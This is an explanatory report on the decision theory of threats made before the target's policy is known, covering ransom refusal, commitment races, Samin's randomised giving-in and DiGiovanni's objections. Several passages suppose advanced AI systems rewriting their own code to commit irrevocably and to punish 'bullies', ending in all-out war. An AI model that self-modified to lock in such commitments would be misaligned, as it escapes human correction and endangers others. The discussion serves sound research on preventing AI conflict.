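# Ex ante and ex post rationality when a threatener commits before seeing the target's policy

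## The problem: a threat made before the target's policy is known

In game theory, a threat is a commitment by one party, the threatener, to harm another, the target, unless the target complies with a demand. Carrying out the threat also hurts the threatener. Targets are often advised to refuse every threat and to make that policy known, because a threatener who expects refusal also expects to hurt himself for nothing, and so has no reason to make the threat. This works only if the threatener expects refusal before he commits. If he binds himself before learning how the target will respond, he can no longer be deterred, and refusal leaves both of them worse off than compliance would have.

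In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that disbelief or obstinacy protects a target only if she shows it before the threatener commits. He wrote that "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" once the messenger has arrived with the threat already in force. Decision theorists have since disagreed about when a firm policy of refusal deters a threatener who commits first. Some hold that it deters him because he will have thought about what sort of target he faces. Others hold that it deters him only if he happened to expect it.

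### A refused ransom and the base game

By 28 October 2023 a criminal gang called Rhysida had copied some 600 gigabytes of the British Library's files, including personal data of readers and staff, and had encrypted or destroyed much of the Library's stock of servers. The gang wanted 20 bitcoin, then worth around £600,000, according to *Key resilience lessons* by Databarracks, a firm that sells recovery services. The Library paid nothing and did not reply. The gang then put the data up for auction and later dumped it on the dark web, according to the Library's review, *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024). The Library also used the review to warn future attackers, pointing to a national policy that is "unambiguously clear that no such payments should be made", in a passage reprinted in Computer Weekly's *British Library opens up over ransomware attack to help others*.

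If Rhysida knew of that policy and believed that the Library would follow it, the attack was a poor way to earn a ransom. If the gang did not know of the policy or did not believe it, the policy could not have deterred the attack that October, though it might help deter attacks on other institutions later. But the gang could also hope to sell the files to someone else, and it took the most damaging step, destroying servers, without waiting for the Library's answer. The recovery bill, which Databarracks puts at £7 million or more, therefore does not measure the cost of refusing to pay.

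A small game shows the structure of the problem without the other details. Its numbers are utilities, which measure how good or bad each party considers an outcome.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target gives in | +4 | −4 |
| Threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out | −2 | −10 |

As Tobias Baumann points out in the essay *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, the no-threat outcome can be set at zero for both players without loss of generality. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in 1959, let the victim comply or resist and then let the threatener punish or accept. The game here has one row fewer because the threatener has given up the option of accepting. Otherwise he would prefer 0 to −2 after a refusal, and a target who knew he was still free to choose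 would refuse. Ellsberg listed several ways to overcome this built-in implausibility, such as putting up forfeits or appearing irrational. The base game assumes the most drastic one, that the threatener binds himself irrevocably.

When is it worth his while? Let G be his gain if the target gives in, C his cost of carrying out the threat, and p his credence (his subjective probability) that the target will give in. Making no threat is worth 0 to him. Making one is worth

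p × G − (1 − p) × C,

which is greater than 0 exactly when

p > C / (G + C).

With G = 4 and C = 2, the threshold is 2/6, or one third. A threatener who thinks the target has a one-half chance of giving in expects to gain 1, so he makes the threat. If he thinks the chance is only one fifth, he expects to lose 0.8 and doesn't make it.

Baumann's example has the same threshold. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Her gain is again twice her cost, so she needs a credence above one third that Bob will pay. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, she would need a credence above five sixths. Baumann's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only where the threatener can gain more than he risks, the demand is smaller than what the target saves by meeting it, and the threat hurts the target more than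 the threatener. The base game meets all three conditions: the threatener can gain 4 and risks 2, the demand is 4 and meeting it saves the target 6, and the threat would hurt the target by 10 and the threatener by 2. Its payoffs therefore don't favour the target from the outset.

The threshold does not include the target's loss of 10 or her actual policy. Both can affect the threatener's choice only through p, his belief when he commits.

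### Threats, warnings and refusals to deal

Schelling used the word "threat" only for statements that commit the speaker to something he would prefer not to do when the time came. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would much prefer not to. In the base game, the threatener's statement is a threat because harming a target who refuses gives him a payoff of −2. If that payoff were +1, he would do better by harming her than by leaving her in peace, so a policy of refusal would give him no reason to hold back.

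Schelling pointed out that committing oneself and announcing the commitment are separate acts. A threatener who commits first changes their own real incentives and then merely reports them in the announcement, so the target in effect receives a true warning.

A threat also differs from an ordinary refusal to trade, though the payoffs alone do not show it. In the last two rows of the table, moving from the carried-out threat to the payment gains each party exactly 6, which looks like an ordinary bargain. Baumann, in a companion essay, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, therefore distinguishes the two by reference to a default, roughly what each party would have done if it had pursued only its own ends. Trade leaves both better off than the default. A shopkeeper who will not lower his price leaves the customer at 0, where she would have been without the shop, whereas a threatener who is refused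 pushes the target down to −10. Baumann concedes that the default is a vague notion. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency counts as extortion if the default is that an egoist walks past, yet most people would call it legitimate. The clear cases are enough here to show that someone who refuses every threat can still haggle.

### Who knows what, and when

A policy is a rule, fixed in advance, for how a party will respond to each situation, including a threat. A commitment is a step that binds a party to a later action, even if taking that action has become against its interests. The threatener can commit to a threat and the target can commit to a policy of refusing, and the outcome depends on what each knows about the other when it commits.

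Suppose the threatener sees the target's policy before he acts, and she cannot change it. If her policy is to give in, he threatens and gains 4. If her policy is to refuse, he would lose 2 by threatening, so he doesn't. The target can work this out beforehand, so she does best to bind herself to refusal. Standard game theory predicts that he makes no threat and both parties get 0.

Suppose the target sees the threatener's commitment while she is still free to choose. She loses 4 if she gives in and 10 if she resists, so she gives in. The threatener foresees this, so he commits and gains 4 at her expense. Schelling compared this to the "last clear chance" doctrine in accident law, because only the target can still prevent the crash once the threatener has committed. In both predictions, the party that visibly commits first has the advantage. Both come from reasoning backwards from the last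 free choice, which game theorists formalise as subgame perfection.

This report covers the remaining case, in which each party commits without having seen what the other has done. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, in a culture where a certain oath is absolutely binding. The oath takes effect when the writer signs, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving both bound to incompatible positions. Schelling noticed that fear of this outcome may keep people from committing at all, but also that a person known to be unreachable has an advantage, since everyone can see that news of a rival commitment will not stop him.

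Backward reasoning gives no answer here, because neither party moves last with full knowledge. There are still two kinds of equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither party would gain by switching alone. In one, the threatener makes the threat and the target gives in. In the other, the threatener makes no threat, and the target's policy is to refuse, or to refuse often enough that a threat would have at most a one-in-three chance of success. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium to expect. If the parties expect different ones, the threatener may threaten while the target refuses, which leads to the outcome in the bottom row of the table. Each party would like to commit first, so the situation can also become a commitment race, in which each hurries to bind itself before learning what the other has done.

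The order of events matters less than it may seem to, because a threatener who commits on Monday after correctly predicting the policy the target will adopt on Tuesday has in effect seen that policy. The target may also be able to predict the threatener. Baumann considers the extreme case of two agents who can read each other's program code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee refusal and give up, or the target might foresee an unshakeable threat and pay. Baumann finds no obvious solution, but reports an argument that if only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better predictor can verify the other side's commitments and must then take them as given.

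### Best beforehand and best in the event

In this game, a strategy can be optimal *ex ante* but not *ex post*. DiGiovanni (2023) defines both terms in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay mainly about conflict between advanced AI systems. A strategy is *ex ante* optimal if it is best given the chooser's uncertainty when choosing. It is *ex post* optimal if it actually leaves the chooser better off than the alternatives would have, given what the other party does or has done.

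If a threatener thinks the target will give in with probability one half, his expected payoff from threatening is +1, so threatening is ex ante optimal. If the target's policy is in fact to refuse, he loses 2, and ex post he would have done better not to threaten. The target's choice can also be optimal ex ante but not ex post. Suppose she believes that a policy of giving in would certainly draw a threat, while a policy of refusing would draw one only a quarter of the time. She would then lose 4 for sure by giving in and 2.5 on average by refusing, so refusing is ex ante optimal. But in the quarter of cases where she refuses and still faces a committed threatener, she would lose 6 less by giving in.

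When these two people meet, each has chosen well given their own beliefs, yet they end at −2 and −10, which is worse for both than either payment or no threat. DiGiovanni argues that conflict is always inefficient ex post, meaning some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved, but that this does not imply either party had a better strategy given what it knew.

The calculation depends on the target's figure of a quarter, which is a belief about how the threatener's behaviour varies with her policy. If she instead takes his choice as given, refusing never helps her. It leaves her 6 worse off if he has threatened and makes no difference if he has not. Whether, and in what sense, she may treat his choice as varying with hers is a question for decision theory.

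### Four decision theories and one coin toss

The two established theories, causal and evidential decision theory, both tell an agent to maximise expected utility, but they differ over which expectation to use. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) says that causal decision theory values an act by its causal effect on the outcome, while evidential decision theory values it by how strongly it correlates with good outcomes. Decades of argument have produced no consensus on which theory is right.

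Functional decision theory, a newer proposal, treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and the agent asks which output would lead to the best result (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017, *Functional Decision Theory*). This matters when someone else has predicted the agent by modelling the same function, because the agent then reasons as if the prediction and the act must match.

In updateless decision theory, which goes back to a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai, an agent chooses a policy rather than individual acts. It chooses the policy that looked best from its prior, the beliefs it held before learning anything from the encounter, and follows that policy even after learning facts that make doing so disadvantageous. The agent can still learn and react to what it learns, as long as the reaction was part of that policy.

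The standard illustration comes from Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A being that is perfectly honest and predicts people accurately tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it pays you a prize, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on tails. You hear about all this after the coin has come up tails. With a prize of $1,000, someone who commits to paying before the toss can expect

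½ × 1,000 − ½ × 100 = 450 dollars,

and someone who will not pay can expect nothing. (Nesov's own prize was $10,000, which makes the commitment worth $4,950.) Once the coin has landed tails, though, paying is simply a loss of $100. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent who follows causal or evidential decision theory keeps the money at that point, and an updateless agent pays. Had you known of the game in advance, Nesov observes, you could have signed a contract that fined you for not paying. The puzzle is what to do when no such chance came.

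A target who faces a committed threat is in roughly the position of the person looking at tails. Refusing leaves her 6 worse off than giving in, and any benefit from a policy of refusing comes in the cases where a threatener anticipated it and left her alone. The analogy fails in one important way, because Nesov stipulates that the being with the coin knows what you would do, while the base game doesn't stipulate that the threatener knows the target's policy. The threatener's credence p may follow that policy closely, loosely or not at all.

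## The case that refusing deters even those who commit first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of functional decision theory, argues that a target can deter even a threatener who commits before seeing her policy, if his committing first makes no difference to her answer. Mikhail Samin has developed this view into a method that does not require her to refuse every time.

### Why the order of moves should not matter

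Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that consequentialists can get caught in races to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. He used "consequentialists" narrowly, to mean agents who choose the best response to whatever their counterpart has done. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who always takes what she can get will accept $1, so a proposer who commits to keeping $9 will get it.

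In a comment on that post, Yudkowsky replied that such races arise only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet an apparently committed opponent. If a target gives in more readily to threateners who have already committed, any threatener who can predict her response has a reason to commit early. In the base game, he commits, she gives in, and she loses 4. If she instead responds to a given demand the same way regardless of who committed first, he gains nothing by committing early. If that response also makes threatening her worse for him than leaving her alone, a threatener who foresees it won't threaten her, and she loses nothing.

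Samin also argues, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, that a target who learns of a commitment before she decides can use that knowledge where it helps her and disregard it where it doesn't. Her reasoning need not depend on when she learned it, and she does not have to bind herself beforehand. Samin cites Parfit's Hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a driver who reads people accurately will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller is going to pay him once they reach town. A traveller who pays on arrival gets the rescue without having committed to pay in advance. Likewise, a good predictor can foresee that a target would in fact refuse even if she has made no earlier commitment, so she does not need to commit before the threatener does.

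Yudkowsky also distrusted the racing argument's conclusion. If whoever commits first wins, an agent too simple to model its opponent beats a cleverer one that foresees the commitment and adapts to it. Baumann reported a similar argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, but Yudkowsky took the result as a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong. He had felt the same about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. He doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew each other well had to defect, so he looked for a decision theory on which they would cooperate. His doubt is a reason to look for a better answer to commitment races, but it doesn't show that one exists.

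*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a question posted on LessWrong, quotes Yudkowsky as also arguing that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, since behaving like one is easy. He adds a third option, Nuke, to the prisoner's dilemma, and both players get −100 if either chooses it. A player facing an opponent who yields to threats can threaten to choose Nuke unless she cooperates while he defects. He would have no reason to set up that threat against a rock that always defects, because nothing he does will change its behaviour. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not from being able to respond to threats.

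The LessWrong question then describes a threatener who nukes the rock anyway. He accepts the occasional loss to show his other victims that turning oneself into a rock is no protection. The example does not refute Yudkowsky, who had made an exception for opponents willing to take a loss to punish particular ways of deciding, but it does show how broad that exception is. Suppose that in the base game each punished refusal frightens later victims into paying the threatener more than 2 in total. Carrying out the threat is then profitable for him overall, and one target's refusal no longer gives him a reason to stop. But this holds only while enough of the later victims pay. If all of them refused, he would lose 2 each time and get nothing back.

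### Giving in some of the time

A target that always refuses loses a lot whenever someone threatens it anyway. Yudkowsky and Samin therefore recommend that the target give in with some probability, set just low enough that the threatener still loses by making the threat.

Take the ultimatum game again, and suppose the responder considers $5 each to be fair. The proposer demands $6, which leaves her $4. If she accepts with probability q, he expects 6q dollars, which is less than the fair $5 exactly when

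q < 5/6.

So she accepts slightly less than five times in six. If she accepts 82% of the time, for example, he expects $4.92, which is less than he would have got by proposing an even split. She expects $3.28, whereas she would have got nothing if she rejected every unfair offer. If he demands $9, she accepts slightly less than five times in nine. In general, if the fair share is F, she accepts a demand of D with a probability just under F/D.

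How far the acceptance probability falls below the proposer's break-even point matters a little. In Samin's version, taken from Yudkowsky's web novel *planecrash*, children divide twelve tokens and consider six each fair. They accept a 7:5 split with slightly less than 6/7 probability, and go somewhat further below 6/8 for an 8:4 split, so that a greedier proposer always does worse. The chance of rejection only has to remove any gain from skewing one's estimate of what is fair in one's own favor. It is not meant as retaliation, since an unfair offer may be an honest mistake.

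A reader of Samin's essay suggested the simpler rule of accepting any offered share with a probability equal to that share. The proposer again does best by offering half, but the responder accepts $4 out of $10 only 40% of the time. Samin prefers the 5/6 rule because 5/6 is the highest acceptance rate that doesn't make the unfair demand more profitable than an even split.

Samin carries the method over to threats with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −100. Samin takes 2 each to be the fair outcome, because the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, and each would then expect ½ × 5 + ½ × (−1) = 2. Now suppose one of them has committed to driving straight on. If the other swerves with probability q, the committed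 driver expects

5q − 100(1 − q) = 105q − 100,

which is less than 2 exactly when q < 102/105, or about 97.1%. Samin therefore has the second driver swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then expects 1.85, a little less than he would have had from the coin toss. The second driver expects −3.97, whereas a driver who never gave in would face a certain −100.

The same steps give a much less comforting result in the base game. The threatener's fair payoff there is 0, which is what he gets if he makes no threat. The target must therefore give in with a probability below C/(G + C), the threshold above which a threat pays, which is one third here. At that limit she expects

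⅓ × (−4) + ⅔ × (−10) = −8.

By giving in just under a third of the time, she improves her position from −10 to about −8 if a threat does come.

The limit rises with C, the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat, so mixing helps her most when carrying out the threat would hurt him badly. The next table varies C and keeps the base game's other payoffs fixed.

| Threatener's cost of carrying out the threat | Limit on how often the target can give in | Target's expected payoff at that limit, if threatened |
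|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4% | −9.9 |
| 2 (base game) | 33.3% | −8.0 |
| 20 | 83.3% | −5.0 |
| 100 | 96.2% | −4.2 |

In Chicken, the committed driver loses 100 in a crash, so even a 3% risk of one makes committing unprofitable. But if carrying out a threat barely hurts the threatener, the target must refuse almost every time to keep the threat unprofitable, and she then suffers nearly the full harm, on average, whenever someone threatens her anyway.

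She also has to know roughly what his cost is. Suppose she gives in 30% of the time because she believes his cost is 2, but it is actually 1. He then expects 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 from threatening her, so her policy attracts threats. Samin advises refusing outright if one knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs. A target who knows something about them can give in with a probability low enough that she is certain he does not gain, on average, from threatening her.

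Even with the right numbers, the policy works only if the threatener believes that the target will let chance decide and then abide by the result. Whenever the roll comes up "refuse", the target would be 6 better off ignoring it. One commenter asked how anyone could announce such a procedure without being accused of gambling with people's lives. Another suggested that a public record of past choices in similar cases might serve instead of a visible die roll.

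Repeated offers make the rule exploitable in another way. If a responder applies it afresh to each proposal, a proposer can open with an outrageous demand, lower it slightly after every rejection, and end up with at least his fair share and often much more. He can still exploit her if she accepts only fair offers after one rejection. Readers of the essay worked through a case in which he demands $9, she accepts half the time, and he offers an even split when she does not. He then averages $7 and she averages $3. Samin's answer is that she should reject all the opening offers of someone who bargains like this and randomise only over his real last offer. The commenter who raised the problem objected that people sometimes have good reasons for returning with a better offer, such as another deal falling through, and that a responder often cannot tell this from a tactic. The base game avoids the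 problem because the threatener commits once, to a single demand.

### Stones, boulders and animals

A threatener might try to escape this arithmetic by making himself unresponsive, so that the target may see no point in trying to influence him. Samin's extreme case is a stone with the word "Threat" written on it, which stands for a player whose behaviour is more or less fixed, in a game whose payoffs are known. He advises the target to treat the stone like any other threatener and give in with the same limited probability. He thinks a target who looks only at what a threatener does, and ignores what is going on inside him, will face far fewer stones.

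Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objected in the comments on Samin's essay. Someone who sees only a stone presumably doesn't know its payoffs, and Samin's rule is to refuse when payoffs are unknown. But a driver should plainly swerve if a boulder is rolling towards her car. She should also swerve for a charging animal too dim to model her thoughts. If she makes these exceptions, other agents have an incentive to look like part of nature, or to avoid modelling anyone in detail.

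Samin replied that the right response depends on how the boulder got there. If swerving doesn't affect whether more boulders come, an agent following functional or updateless decision theory swerves, and it is doubtful whether this even counts as giving in. If someone made the boulder to influence how people respond, the agent should not swerve. He applied the same test to changed preferences. Tenants should pay their rent, because a landlord evicts people who don't pay in order to let the flat to someone who will. But if someone had turned himself into an agent who enjoys evicting people so that they would pay him, his demand would still be a threat.

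Another commenter extended the test to messengers. A company may use customer-service staff who have no authority to offer a refund, however good the customer's argument is. The company still gains if the customer gives up, so the customer's real opponent is the company. Likewise, someone who turns himself into a stone must first decide to do so, and a policy of refusing stones can deter that decision even though it has no effect on him once he is a stone.

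This answers the objection where the target can tell the two kinds of boulder apart. Where she can't, she needs a single policy for both, and the base game's numbers show what it costs. Suppose giving way costs her 4 and standing firm costs her 10, whether the hazard is natural or a disguised threat. She will meet n natural hazards whatever she does. If she always gives way, she will also attract s disguised threats, and will lose 4(n + s) in total. If she gives way just under a third of the time, the disguised threats stay away, but each natural hazard now costs her about 8, for a total of 8n. Always giving way is cheaper as long as

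4(n + s) < 8n, that is, s < n.

If natural hazards outnumber the impostors she would attract, the target does better to swerve for all of them, so impostors gain by posing as boulders, as Wei Dai feared. Once impostors outnumber the natural hazards, she does better to stand firm most of the time, which limits the opportunity. Samin himself suggested a mixed response for the case in which some agents can turn into animals and the target cannot tell which animals are agents. She could sometimes, at random, use a tranquilliser gun on a charging animal.

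Samin's test also covers threateners who did not study their target. He would refuse a boulder even if its maker had merely expected that some possible agents would swerve. The maker may never have thought about this target, so refusing protects her only if his guess about agents in general reflects what targets like her actually do. A threatener can also use the same reasoning and resolve to ignore the target's policy just as she ignores his commitment, which is the core of DiGiovanni's reply to Samin.

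### The fair split and the missing theory

All these probabilities depend on a figure for the fair outcome. The two sides don't have to agree on it, because the responder can use her own figure and still leave the proposer no reason to ask for more. But he has to know or be able to guess her figure before he makes his demand. Even then, honest disagreement costs them money. If he sincerely thinks $6 is his fair share and she thinks it is $5, she rejects his demand about one time in six, and together they lose $1.67 of the $10 on average. If he sincerely thinks he deserves $9, they lose about $4.44. The first loss is modest because an even split is such an obvious standard for dividing money. One of Samin's readers argued that real disputes have so many dimensions that honest estimates could be much further apart, and that the method might then be almost as wasteful as never giving in.

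Samin mentions several possible standards, including people's intuitive sense of fairness and the Shapley value, which credits each party with its average contribution to what they achieve together. He does not claim that all agents would choose the same standard. He also does not think a target should generally revise hers when others keep rejecting it. Children learning to play together might do so, but an adult dealing with an alien mind probably should not, and certainly not towards an unequal split. If repeated rejection could change her standard, a stubborn opponent would have a reason to keep rejecting it.

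In a pure threat, the fair outcome seems easier to state if there is an agreed default, since the threatener is entitled to nothing for leaving the target alone. But Baumann found that default hard to define. A threatener who believes the target already owes him the money will think his demand is fair and that she wrongs him by refusing.

Wei Dai's other objection was that nobody had derived these recommendations from a decision theory. Samin says that followers of "logical decision theory", a family that includes functional and updateless decision theory, would act as he describes. Wei Dai asked whether Samin could state a version from which the results followed mathematically. Another commenter recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem. The arithmetic proves only that a threatener who correctly foresees the target's probabilities does worse by threatening her than by leaving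 her alone. It takes the fair outcome as given and assumes that her answer can influence a commitment he has already made. A full theory would have to justify both.

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Wei Dai doubted that a good general solution exists even in principle. Wei Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 with little progress, and saw others stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one particular game, but Wei Dai did not know how to generalise the reasoning, even informally. Wei Dai found it just as plausible that clever agents would all try to win the race by whatever tricks they could find, or would mix racing with trade and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he did not know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, to rule out proposals he considered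 naive, and did not claim to have derived a solution from first principles.

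## The case that the threatener's prior decides

A threatener who expects most targets to give in may commit to threatening one who never will. In April 2026 DiGiovanni and Samin argued over what follows from this. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* had set out plans for research on changes to bargaining that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Samin commented that smart agents who follow a logical decision theory would avoid such conflicts anyway. He pointed to his own essay on giving in to threats, which argued that it doesn't matter if the other side commits first, because threatening an agent with the right policy is a losing move.

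DiGiovanni replied that this ignores the real problem. Threatening such an agent is irrational for someone who knows her policy, but the threatener may have expected a different policy when he committed. DiGiovanni also thought it debatable whether functional decision theory, as usually defined, tells an agent never to give in.

### A good bet against the wrong target

Suppose that in the base game the threatener can't tell targets apart but knows that half of them would give in. A threat is then worth 1 to him on average, so he commits. His target turns out to refuse, leaving him with −2 and her with −10. He has lost, but he would have come out ahead by making the same choice against everyone in that population. Her policy could not have deterred him, because he committed without seeing it.

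The target's policy could have influenced the threatener only through his estimate of how many targets give in. Suppose fifty of a hundred targets would give in. If one of the fifty resolves to refuse from now on, the value of a threat falls from 1 to 0.94. Seventeen of the fifty must switch before threats stop being worthwhile, and the threatener must know or guess that they have. A target also can't solve the problem by giving in only some of the time. If she gives in 30% of the time, a threatener who knew this would expect to lose 0.2 and would leave her alone, but one who thinks the figure is 50% threatens her anyway, and she loses 8.2 on average.

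In his 2023 essay, DiGiovanni asked what it would take for a policy of making fair demands and resisting unfair ones to prevent conflict if the parties must commit before they can communicate. The policy would work if nearly all capable agents adopted it, but then they would have to reason about bargaining in much the same way. It would also work if the counterpart of an agent who adopts it chose his policy as the best response to hers, but DiGiovanni saw no reason to be confident of this. She doesn't choose her policy in response to his because she doesn't want to be exploited, and he may decide not to respond to hers for a similar reason. DiGiovanni argued that it is enough for conflict if some counterparts think this way and demand more for themselves in the hope that many others will comply.

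One reader of that essay suggested less ambitious reasons for moderation. An agent might see from its counterpart's code that the counterpart will reject a high demand, or it might have evidence that most agents accept only terms that are roughly fair. DiGiovanni agreed that both were important possibilities. But an agent that has committed to a high demand can also hope that others will read its code and accept what is left. Anyone who thinks that some agents have already committed to high demands also has a reason not to insist on fair terms with every agent.

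The same reader argued that agents who make useful commitments will prosper, so we should expect successful agents to act as logical decision theories recommend. DiGiovanni replied that an agent benefits from being the kind that others treat better once they have observed it. That doesn't show that it also benefits from acting in ways that would have influenced others if those others had been able to observe its actions. An agent might have gained a great deal from keeping its commitments, but if it then meets a stranger to whom it has never credibly announced anything, its record can't change what the stranger has already decided.

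A refuser can still keep the threatener from profiting. In a discussion of commitment races, Kokotajlo proposed building agents with a near-absolute rule against being exploited. DiGiovanni objected that such a rule deters only those who respond to it. Kokotajlo answered that exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit, so threats cannot exploit someone who never gives in, although they can still make her very unhappy. DiGiovanni accepted this. In the base game, refusing denies the threatener his payoff of 4 but still leaves the target at −10. DiGiovanni added that the threatener need not be obviously stupid, contrary to Yudkowsky's suggestion, since he made the commitment for its expected benefit.

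### The same argument from the other side

In a comment on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published DiGiovanni's agenda, made a more general version of the objection. The target and the threatener seem to face the same decision about whether to adopt a strategy that depends on what the other does. The target would ignore the threatener's commitment because this gives threateners an incentive to leave her alone, and the threatener would likewise ignore her policy because this gives targets an incentive to give in.

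The two arguments match closely in the base game. A threatener can either check a target's policy before he decides or commit without checking, and a target can either give in to committed threats or refuse them all. The table gives the threatener's payoff first.

| | Target gives in to committed threats | Target refuses all threats |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener checks her policy first | +4, −4 | 0, 0 |
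| Threatener commits blind | +4, −4 | −2, −10 |

If the target's policy is fixed, the threatener never gains by committing before he sees it. Compared with checking first, his payoff is the same if she gives in and 2 lower if she refuses. Committing blind can benefit him only by influencing what targets do. A target does best to refuse if she expects him to check, and to give in if she expects him to commit blind.

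Refusal has the same structure. If his commitment is fixed, she never gains by refusing, so refusal benefits her only through its effect on threateners who check. Samin advises a target to disregard the fact that a threatener has already committed, but by the same reasoning a threatener can disregard the fact that she has already resolved to refuse. If both follow this advice, they end up in the bottom-right cell of the table.

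Yudkowsky's responder sometimes rejects unfair offers in order to shape the proposer's incentives. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post described how a proposer could shape hers in turn, by punishing her in proportion to how far her standard of fairness is from his own. Her best response to that policy is to adopt his standard. Yudkowsky denied that sufficiently smart agents would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other. He said he would respond to such an opponent in a way that no extra sophistication could change. The commenter agreed that an agent could do this, but asked why most would, since rejecting a bad offer also hurts the agent who rejects it.

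The symmetry is not perfect, and people on both sides have suggested differences that might break it. The researcher from the Center on Long-Term Risk mentioned that targets might cooperate. In the example with a hundred targets, if seventeen switched together, they would protect everyone, including those who still would have given in. DiGiovanni noted that more kinds of agents accept fair demands than unfair ones, because fair demands are in some sense symmetric, and that evolution tends to favour a taste for such fairness. Kokotajlo pointed out in later comments that aggressive agents waste resources on fights and may drive others to unite against them. He also expected many agents to have learned or evolved defences against exploitation.

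Other differences favour the threatener. Kokotajlo argued in his original post that advanced AI systems might bind themselves much more firmly than people can, by altering their code. Some would also be harder to retaliate against, and reputation might restrain them less. Wei Dai observed that humans often give in to threats, so AI systems that learn from humans or defer to them might do so too. The threatener also has less to lose in the base game. If both parties are stubborn, he ends up 2 worse off than if he had checked, and she ends up 6 worse off than if she had given in.

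The researcher who raised the symmetry argument suspected that Yudkowsky knew of it, and either thought the differences in favour of targets were very strong or trusted superintelligent agents to find an answer. The researcher was not persuaded that those differences were strong enough to make the danger unimportant. Even if they are, they deter a threatener who commits first only by changing what he has reason to expect of targets. They are facts about the population he faces, and he has to know or guess them before he commits. That fits DiGiovanni's account better than the idea that refusal works whatever the threatener believed.

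### The incentive to commit early

In 2019, Kokotajlo described how agents might come to make commitments while knowing so little about each other. He called consequentialists, in his narrow sense of the term, bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. He also called them cowards because they give in to credible threats, whatever the history behind them, unless they worry enough about their reputation.

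The outcome of a commitment race between agents depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on the time at which it commits. An agent that works out what its counterpart has committed to will adapt to it, so it has a reason to bind itself before it thinks very hard about the counterpart. The agents would do better as a group if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner, when it knows less. Kokotajlo used this point to answer the objection that clever agents would never make such foolish commitments, arguing that they may have to make them before they have become clever in the relevant ways.

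In his main example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory, then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing the gains from an agreement. When they meet many years later, each finds that the other is demanding too much, and they end up in all-out war, though each has only followed its policy of standing up to bullies. A policy of refusing threats therefore does not guarantee peace even between two agents who both follow one, if they committed to different definitions of a threat.

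### Updateless agents and the value of not knowing

An updateless agent may be able to get the benefits of an early commitment without making one, because it can still follow the policy that looked best from its prior, whatever it learns later. Some versions of the idea also let the agent ask what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepted that this could prevent one kind of mistake, in which an agent commits to a bad policy only because it hadn't thought of another fair way to divide the gains. But he called it a big assumption that an agent could reason this way at the critical moment and convince others that it was doing so. Even if it could, it would still have an incentive to ignore the other side's demands.

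This makes the problem harder to solve than an ordinary lack of information. If two countries fight because each doubts the other's claims about its strength, reliable evidence could help them settle. But in a commitment race, an agent that waits to learn its counterpart's demand gives up the chance to influence that demand, so it may not want evidence about it.

Martín Soto, who had worked on updateless decision theory with Abram Demski, described this in 2024 as a trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. His first illustration is a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin toss is replaced by whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. The agent doesn't know the digit, so from its present point of view a policy of paying has a good expected return. If it learns the digit and acts on it, it will refuse to pay when it is on the losing side, and a being that predicts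 this will not pay out on the winning side. But knowing the digit could be useful for something else, and the agent can't always tell in advance which facts will help it and which it would do better not to act on.

The base game has the same trade-off. If half of all targets would give in, committing blind is worth 1 to the threatener on average. If he could find out each target's policy first, he would threaten only those who would give in and would make

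½ × 4 = 2

on average. So checking is worth an extra 1 to him as long as the targets' policies stay as they are. But if targets can foresee that he checks, some who would have given in will refuse instead. Once fewer than a quarter of them still give in, he makes less than 1 by checking, and he would have done better to commit blind. Whether he should look therefore depends on how many targets he thinks would switch, which is another belief he has to form without looking.

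Soto argued that the threatener can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which parts to use, because the same problem arises for that decision. If it depends on what he has learned, targets can exploit that dependence. If it doesn't, he has in effect decided from his prior. Even thinking about what a target is likely to do is a way of learning about her, so an agent who worries about losing its advantage may be tempted to stop thinking early.

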